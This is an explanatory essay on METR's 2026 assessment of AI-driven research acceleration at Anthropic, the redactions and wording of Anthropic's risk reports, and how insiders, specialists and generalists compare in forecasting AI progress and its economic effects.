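According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR did the study at Anthropic's invitation, assigning the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

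*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports limits on METR's access: Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR relied instead on Anthropic's records and staff statements. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

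METR's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Unreleased models have no launch date, so Anthropic supplied the date each one became available to most employees, which put them on the same timeline as the public models. METR then compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
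|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using the unpublished evidence as well | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. Brinsa says that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

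Most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. That would mean Anthropic made two years of progress, at the old pace, in the past year. A speedup of 1.3 times would mean just under 16 months of progress, and 3 times would mean three years. All these figures apply to what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

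METR also had to decide what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors, such as hiring, had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

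Most of this was AI helping people do research. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before the report was published, and told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

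According to Bot Mutiny, METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't disclose, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and Anthropic's own forecasts. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them by saying the information was commercially sensitive. This is plausible, since a rival who knew which part of training was improving fastest would know where to spend its money, but anyone forecasting the next few years needs the same information.

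METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, so the redactions don't bias its conclusions, but missing access could. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. But Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Because METR's finding went against its expectations, it is easier to believe than a similar claim from a company leader telling investors what they hope to hear.

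Anthropic does not always redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing from their October review of a different part of its risk report, although it could have vetoed the review. They relied only on the internal version of the report, so they had seen far fewer secrets.

### Two versions of the August risk report

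Anthropic's August risk report also covered the speed of its research. The company had reason to word this carefully, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than more compute or other inputs.

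In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic also said it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold, because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with its models.

METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

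The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it was also consistent with a speed-up of 1.2, which would have been much less alarming. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

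This selective emphasis makes progress look slower, whereas AI companies are usually accused of exaggerating it. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate its speed, but in a safety report it also has a reason to present itself as below its own threshold. Anthropic may also have left out the higher figures because they were uncertain or useful to rivals. By early November it was telling investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought it already had.

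### A forecast that changed in three months

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, had last updated its forecasts in August. Its model includes the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, and each forecaster runs it with their own assumptions. Kokotajlo's assumptions were the most aggressive, but his version still gave less than a 4% chance that, by November 2026, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7.

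Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of just that size. A rough calculation gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

times as fast. This put reality about five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's well-known scenario, which many readers had considered far too fast.

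The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's assessment, all the authors expected it in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest of several reasons for the change.

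Forecasters who see a surprising measurement also have to consider that the measurement is wrong. Suppose the chance of a speed-up this large really was 4%, and that METR would report one 70% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it had not. The chance that it had happened would then rise only to

(0.04 × 0.70) ÷ (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 0.028 ÷ 0.124 ≈ 23%.

The authors moved their forecasts much further because they concluded that their model had been wrong, although they were not confident about why. They checked the new date with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of those methods also used Anthropic's figures, including what its staff said about their own productivity, so those checks were not independent.

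Some of the surprise came from Anthropic's choice of words. The group made its August forecasts at about the time the company was telling the public "not yet by a factor of 2" while writing privately that the factor might already have passed 2. A speed-up of 1.7 would have been much harder to dismiss if the private figures had been public.

### Do insiders know something decisive?

AI company staff sometimes suggest that outsiders would expect AGI much sooner if they could see what insiders see. In December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against deferring to these insiders. They accepted that companies know how their unreleased models perform. But because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their methods, they put this advantage at a few months at most, which matters little for a forecast three years ahead. They also thought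 that people overestimate what companies know, and said that whistleblowers who spoke up had turned out to be speculating much like everyone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor also did not think technical skill was a reason to defer to insiders, because universities have plenty of it and most forecasts extend a trend in ways that take little expertise. Business and social conditions also affect the pace of AI, and engineers tend to neglect them. Narayanan and Kapoor weighed the insiders' small advantages against their commercial interest in what they say.

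Some evidence from 2026 supports them, since outsiders had noticed that AI was speeding up well before METR went to Anthropic. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying its model Claude Opus 5.5.

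Secret evidence can also be poor, and less useful than public evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an argument from Anthropic's February risk report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research.

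Even the evidence behind the November assessment was less conclusive than outsiders might think. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. After eleven weeks with it, the evaluators would not have been surprised by either 1.3 times or 3 times.

Other evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. The clearest example is how little outsiders could work out from Anthropic's disclosure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that AI coding tools had at least doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and even if Kwa was right, doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of progress.

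Cotra's simple model shows why. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of their speed-up, so researchers must work nine times as fast for methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

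Kwa's doubling gives a much smaller result in the same model. Methods would improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and total progress would be

½ × 1.4 + ½ × 1 = 1.2

times as fast. That is a minimum, because Kwa inferred *at least* a doubling and considered only coding tools. But it is close to what a well-informed outsider expected. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate was about 2.

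The unreleased models also provided evidence that the acceleration was a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have explained the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models made that explanation much harder to defend. The difference matters a great deal to forecasters because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same few months, whereas a lasting change of pace brings the distant ones forward by years.

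Mowshowitz thought outsiders should not have been surprised that progress was speeding up, because staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying so publicly for some time. The staff seem to have been right, but outsiders had good reasons to discount claims from people with shares in the companies, and hype would have sounded much the same. Before METR arrived, outsiders had heard the conclusion but had neither the evidence for it nor an account from someone without a stake who had seen that evidence.

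### Spies and amateurs

Intelligence agencies have tested whether secret information improves forecasts. In the early 2010s, American analysts with security clearances traded on an internal prediction market about world events, while volunteers in forecasting tournaments answered many of the same questions using public sources.

After the Institute for Progress corrected the claim that volunteers outperformed analysts by 30%, no significant difference remained between the two groups. The analysts could see classified material, but they did not measurably outperform volunteers who read the news. This casts doubt on the assumption that access to secret information determines who forecasts better.

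There are several possible reasons. Newspapers report a lot about elections and wars, and for many questions there may have been no useful secret. Where one did exist, analysts with other work to do may not have looked for it, or may have had little reason to trade carefully. AI companies' secrets often bear more directly on the question being forecast. An engineer asked how well the next model will score on a benchmark may have already seen its results. But the same engineer knows little more than a newspaper reader about whether Congress will restrict the model or how quickly hospitals will buy it.

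People also tend to overrate information because it is secret. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported foreign policy experiments in which participants judged the same information to be of higher quality when told it had been secret than when told it had been public. Readers of METR's assessment could easily make the same mistake and imagine that the "redacted evidence" is more conclusive than METR described.

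### Months or decades

How much a secret matters to a forecast depends on whether it concerns AI's current capabilities or its rate of progress. The table covers milestones that would be one, five and thirty years away at the old pace of progress. It shows when each would arrive, depending on which facts outsiders were missing.

| Expected wait at the old pace | Company is secretly three months ahead | Pace has doubled and stays doubled | Pace has doubled but returns to normal after two years |
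|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 years | 4 years 9 months | 2½ years | 3 years |
| 30 years | 29 years 9 months | 15 years | 28 years |

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the first kind of secret, a lead of a few months, and they were right that it hardly affects a distant forecast. METR's finding of a faster pace was of the second kind. It halves the wait for a milestone a year away, whether or not the faster pace lasts. The effect on a milestone thirty years away depends on whether that pace lasts, which Anthropic's staff cannot learn from their own records. What insiders have seen therefore earns their forecasts for next year extra weight, but it adds very little weight to their forecasts for 2050.

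This division no longer holds if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of that process leads to superintelligence within about a year. A secret about this year's research would then matter for everything afterwards, including milestones that LEAP's experts place in the middle of the century. A shortage of compute, data or new ideas could stop the process early. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no such bottleneck holding Anthropic back, but the company redacted the analysis, so outside forecasters cannot judge how soon one might appear.

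## Knowledge divided between teams, companies and disciplines

If Anthropic had published its whole analysis of what might slow its research, outsiders would have learned how much computing power the company expects to need. To judge whether it will get that much, they would still have had to ask someone who knows how fast chip factories and power stations can expand. They would also have needed an economist to estimate what the resulting AI might do to economic growth. Knowledge stays divided even when companies disclose it, because someone still has to find the pieces, understand them and fit them together.

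### Teams and rival companies

Colleagues at the same company can be surprised by each other's results. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote that people at a frontier company usually know months early what the best models can do. But he added, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that this result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI." In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown said that the team had three people and that Alex Wei did most of the work.

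A poll of OpenAI's researchers shortly before the announcement would have included many who did not know how good their company's AI had become at mathematics. Neither account describes the project as restricted. If a company limits a project to named staff, its other employees will presumably know even less.

Google DeepMind's model won gold at the same Olympiad, but when OpenAI announced its result, the public knew of DeepMind's only as a rumour (The Decoder, 2025). Demis Hassabis later explained, in another post quoted by Willison, that DeepMind had waited because the Olympiad's board wanted independent experts to verify the results first. Brown said the two companies had used somewhat different approaches, and he took their parallel success as a sign of how fast AI was progressing (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Someone who knew of only one gold medal would have had less reason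 to be confident in that conclusion, because a single success might have come from one team's lucky idea.

That gap closed quickly because both companies wanted people to know they had won. They have much less reason to announce failures. If three companies try the same method and it fails, each may blame its own engineers, and nobody learns that the method may be at fault.

### What each discipline knows

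AI researchers know how models score on benchmarks, but a high score does not make a model useful at work. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI 2027 team and their critics Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is important, but disagree about its size. People who work in hospitals and accountancy firms are best placed to estimate it for their own fields, but few of them follow AI benchmarks. Power engineers and lawyers hold other relevant knowledge, such as how long it takes to connect a data centre to the grid and who is liable if a machine misreads a scan.

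When part of a question belongs to another field, specialists often assume that part won't change. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that most academic forecasts of AI's economic effects assume that AI will not improve, and cited the work of the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu as one example. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with the economist Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. Much of the gap comes from their different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's figure is little help in predicting the effects of much better AI, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast that includes them.

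### A forecast in three steps

Consider the forecast that AI will greatly raise economic growth by 2035, meaning that America's growth rate at least doubles. Suppose that this requires AI able to do most office work, then enough chips, electricity and legal permission for companies to use it widely, and finally an economy that grows much faster as a result. An AI researcher gives the first of these a probability of 0.7. Specialists in energy and law give wide use a probability of 0.5 *if* AI is able to do the work. An economist gives faster growth a probability of 0.6 *if* companies use such AI widely. The probability of the whole forecast is

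P(able) × P(widely used, given able) × P(faster growth, given able and widely used) = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21.

If a journalist asks only the AI researcher, and the researcher thinks only about AI, the headline figure will be 70%. Averaging the three answers gives 60%, which is nearly three times too high. Averaging works when people have answered the same question, but these three answered different ones.

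The specialists could instead each estimate the whole chain and guess at the parts they don't know.

| Forecaster | AI able to do the work | Wide use, if able | Faster growth, if widely used | Whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist judges their own step | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| AI researcher who expects few problems elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Economist who expects AI to stay much as it is | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

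The AI researcher is right about AI and the economist is right about economics, yet one answer is 19 times the other.

Leaving out the "if" can also distort the result. Someone who asks a power engineer whether there will be enough electricity, without mentioning AI that can do office work, may get an answer of 0.8 because the engineer is picturing today's demand. The result would then be 0.34. The engineer's answer could also be too low, since investors who had seen such AI might pay for power stations that nobody would otherwise build.

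A chain like this can also give too low a probability, because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. AI might speed up growth by transforming a few industries without doing most office work. There is a 65% chance that AI either can't do the work or doesn't come into wide use. If growth still had a 10% chance of doubling in those cases, the total probability would rise from 0.21 to about 0.28 (0.21 + 0.65 × 0.1).

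### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities tried to find out which part of the chain people disagree about. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

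Participants read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, much like LEAP's. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth, employment and inequality, both overall and assuming each scenario had come true. Even an economist who thought rapid progress very unlikely therefore had to forecast its economic effects.

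To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues used a standard result in statistics. If *Y* is economic growth and *S* is the scenario, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term measures how much growth varies within a scenario, and the second measures how much average growth differs between scenarios. The researchers then split each term into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them.

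| Source of variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation was uncertainty rather than disagreement. The disagreement was almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy rather than how good AI would become. Cunningham had concluded the opposite in an earlier analysis, which the study quotes: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

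The 0.3% does not mean that the economists agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But their disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so moving 13.3 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only

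0.133 × (3.3 − 2.0) ≈ 0.17 percentage points

to expected growth. When the economists all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts still ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points. Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, where the most extreme forecasters assume far more powerful AI than this panel did.

The scenarios were also open to interpretation. Each combined mental work with robotics, so two people who both assumed rapid progress may have pictured different machines. The method would count the resulting disagreement as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because participants' written reasons described broadly similar futures.

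The problem is worse for the forecasts of 2050, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part, predicts growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. The median superforecaster expected 2.5% in the late 2040s. The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, so the choice of scenario made little difference to the forecast. Much of this dispute is probably about what AI will be able to do after 2030, but the method treats it as a dispute about economics. The post also argues that, over such a long period, nobody can cleanly separate AI's abilities from its adoption. AI that could start and run its own companies would not have to wait for existing ones to adopt it.

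The survey had no separate groups of chip designers, power engineers or lawyers. Economists explained their modest growth forecasts partly by pointing out how slowly electricity and personal computers had spread, which economists have studied closely. They also cited shortages of energy, chips and data centres, which are outside their field. The median economist expected AI to use 4% of American electricity in 2030, or 7.4% if progress was rapid, but training in economics gives no special insight into either number.

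### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne studied experts who judge matters outside their field. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Medical researchers tested the idea and found it did not work.

Pauling is an easy case because he had clearly strayed into medicine. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. AI's effect on jobs is one such question. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the median economist in Karger's survey expected 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress. Both forecasts depend on knowledge of unreleased models, which Amodei knows more about, and of how labour markets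 absorb new technology, which the economists know more about.

Experts who make judgements outside their own field often argue that their skills carry over. Ballantyne doubts this, citing research on how poorly people transfer what they have learned to new settings. In one study, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street failed similar problems with pencil and paper at school. Experts with no record of good judgement in a second field therefore have little reason to assume they are good at it, and may know too little to notice their own mistakes.

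Ballantyne recommends that experts learn the other field, work with people who know it, or make only conditional claims. An economist who says "*if* AI can do most office work by 2032, growth will reach 4%" stays within economics. The three-step forecast also needs this kind of answer, but interviewers seldom ask for it, and a headline writer may well drop the "if".

### When groups fail to pool what they know

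Putting all the specialists in one room seems an obvious solution. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. The other two each had four good and four bad, and the rest of every profile was neutral.

The experimenters gave every member of 18 groups all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. The four students in each group still had every fact between them, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might know different things, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

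Discussion often made things worse. In groups whose information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus argue that people tend to bring up facts that support what they already think, and that a group is more likely to hear a fact that several members know. For example, if each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

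Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar pattern in groups of three choosing which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to just one member.

If everyone at a meeting about AI and growth has seen the latest benchmark scores, but only one person knows that the local grid has no spare capacity until 2033, these experiments suggest that the group will spend its time discussing the benchmarks. But the students had no areas of expertise to show who might know what, and Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each student's share suggested the wrong conclusion. Groups of specialists may do better, especially if the chair asks each of them what they know that the others don't.

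### Can a well-read generalist do it alone?

Most of what power engineers and economists know is published, so perhaps one careful reader can combine it without bringing the experts together. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne considers the drawbacks of crossing into other fields but ignores the benefits. In *Mind the guardrails*, the philosophers Levy and Varley also think that such trespassers often have the skills and evidence they need, but add that trespassers must know whom to defer to and how much.

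LEAP offers some support for generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts. The median expert forecast that the world's largest data centres would be able to draw 92 gigawatts by 2030, and the median superforecaster forecast 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both forecasts fell within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62–108 gigawatts, so a generalist who had read the agency's report would have done about as well as the experts.

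Groups can also agree because they are relying on the same information. In Karger's survey, every group, including the public, had a median forecast of 2.4% or 2.5% for growth to 2030. The specialists may have had nothing useful to add. Another explanation, which Karger and colleagues consider possible, is that all the groups stayed close to the past growth rates that the survey displayed prominently.

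A larger difficulty for generalists is that published estimates may be incompatible. Someone who gives AI a 70% chance of being able to do most office work needs to know how such AI would affect growth, but most of the economics literature is about AI that has stopped improving. In October 2025 Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that assumed AGI. In one, the economy triples in 15 years, growing about 7.6% a year. In the other, world output has grown tenfold by the time AI automates all work in 2034. Choosing between them requires combining knowledge of AI and economics, which neither field has yet done.

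## How the forecasts of each group have turned out

Nobody can yet say which of those two economic forecasts is closer, but many narrower predictions about AI have reached their target dates since 2022. Readers can use these to compare the groups' accuracy without first deciding who is biased or who knows most.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

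Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
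| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the experts gave each one a higher probability than the superforecasters did. The four results were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that raised all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they give the experts a lead of roughly 2.5 to one (24.6 ÷ 9.7). Multiplying the four separate ratios (21.4 ÷ 9.3, 25 ÷ 7.2 and so on) would overstate the lead, at about 65 to one.

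Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on green technology.

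Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, such as the use of a weapon, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

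Short-run accuracy did not show whose views of the long run to trust, although the organisers had also hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

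### LEAP against events

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute have found that AI progress has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Below 32% for most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
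| Longest task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

All five forecasts were too low or look certain to be, though some of the misses are less striking than they seem. The median expert expected models to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score about five years earlier. But as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the score rested on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% comes to about two problems. With so few problems, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 12 percentage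 points. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so the forecast was surely too low, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The third row is METR's time horizon, which the panel forecast from an outdated figure. The survey opened on 20 April 2026 and gave panelists 1.5 hours as the longest horizon so far. Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that month, but METR did not publish the model's result until 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The median expert forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, about 2.3 times the figure in the survey. The same growth from 3.1 hours would have given roughly seven hours. Todd, who had forecast six hours, thought in October that this was on track. Much of the panel's error may therefore have come from outdated information rather than poor judgement.

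### Volunteers who expected rapid progress

AI Digest's survey about 2025 had 421 participants. Most were junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If a bias towards fast progress makes forecasts inaccurate, theirs should have been much too high. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
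|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is roughly expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
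| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The volunteers predicted benchmark scores fairly well. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on OSWorld. Their biggest miss was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, partly because they overestimated how much companies would keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

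The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate, and too low. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, in which OpenAI's share dated from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. Some had expected job losses and fears about safety to alarm voters, but neither had much effect on the polls in 2025.

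The volunteers also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The average Brier score is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, and a fourth, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

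### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, contains dozens of numbers that people can check, which is unusual for a dramatic story about AI. It describes what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, with AI taking over AI research during 2027. Their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030.

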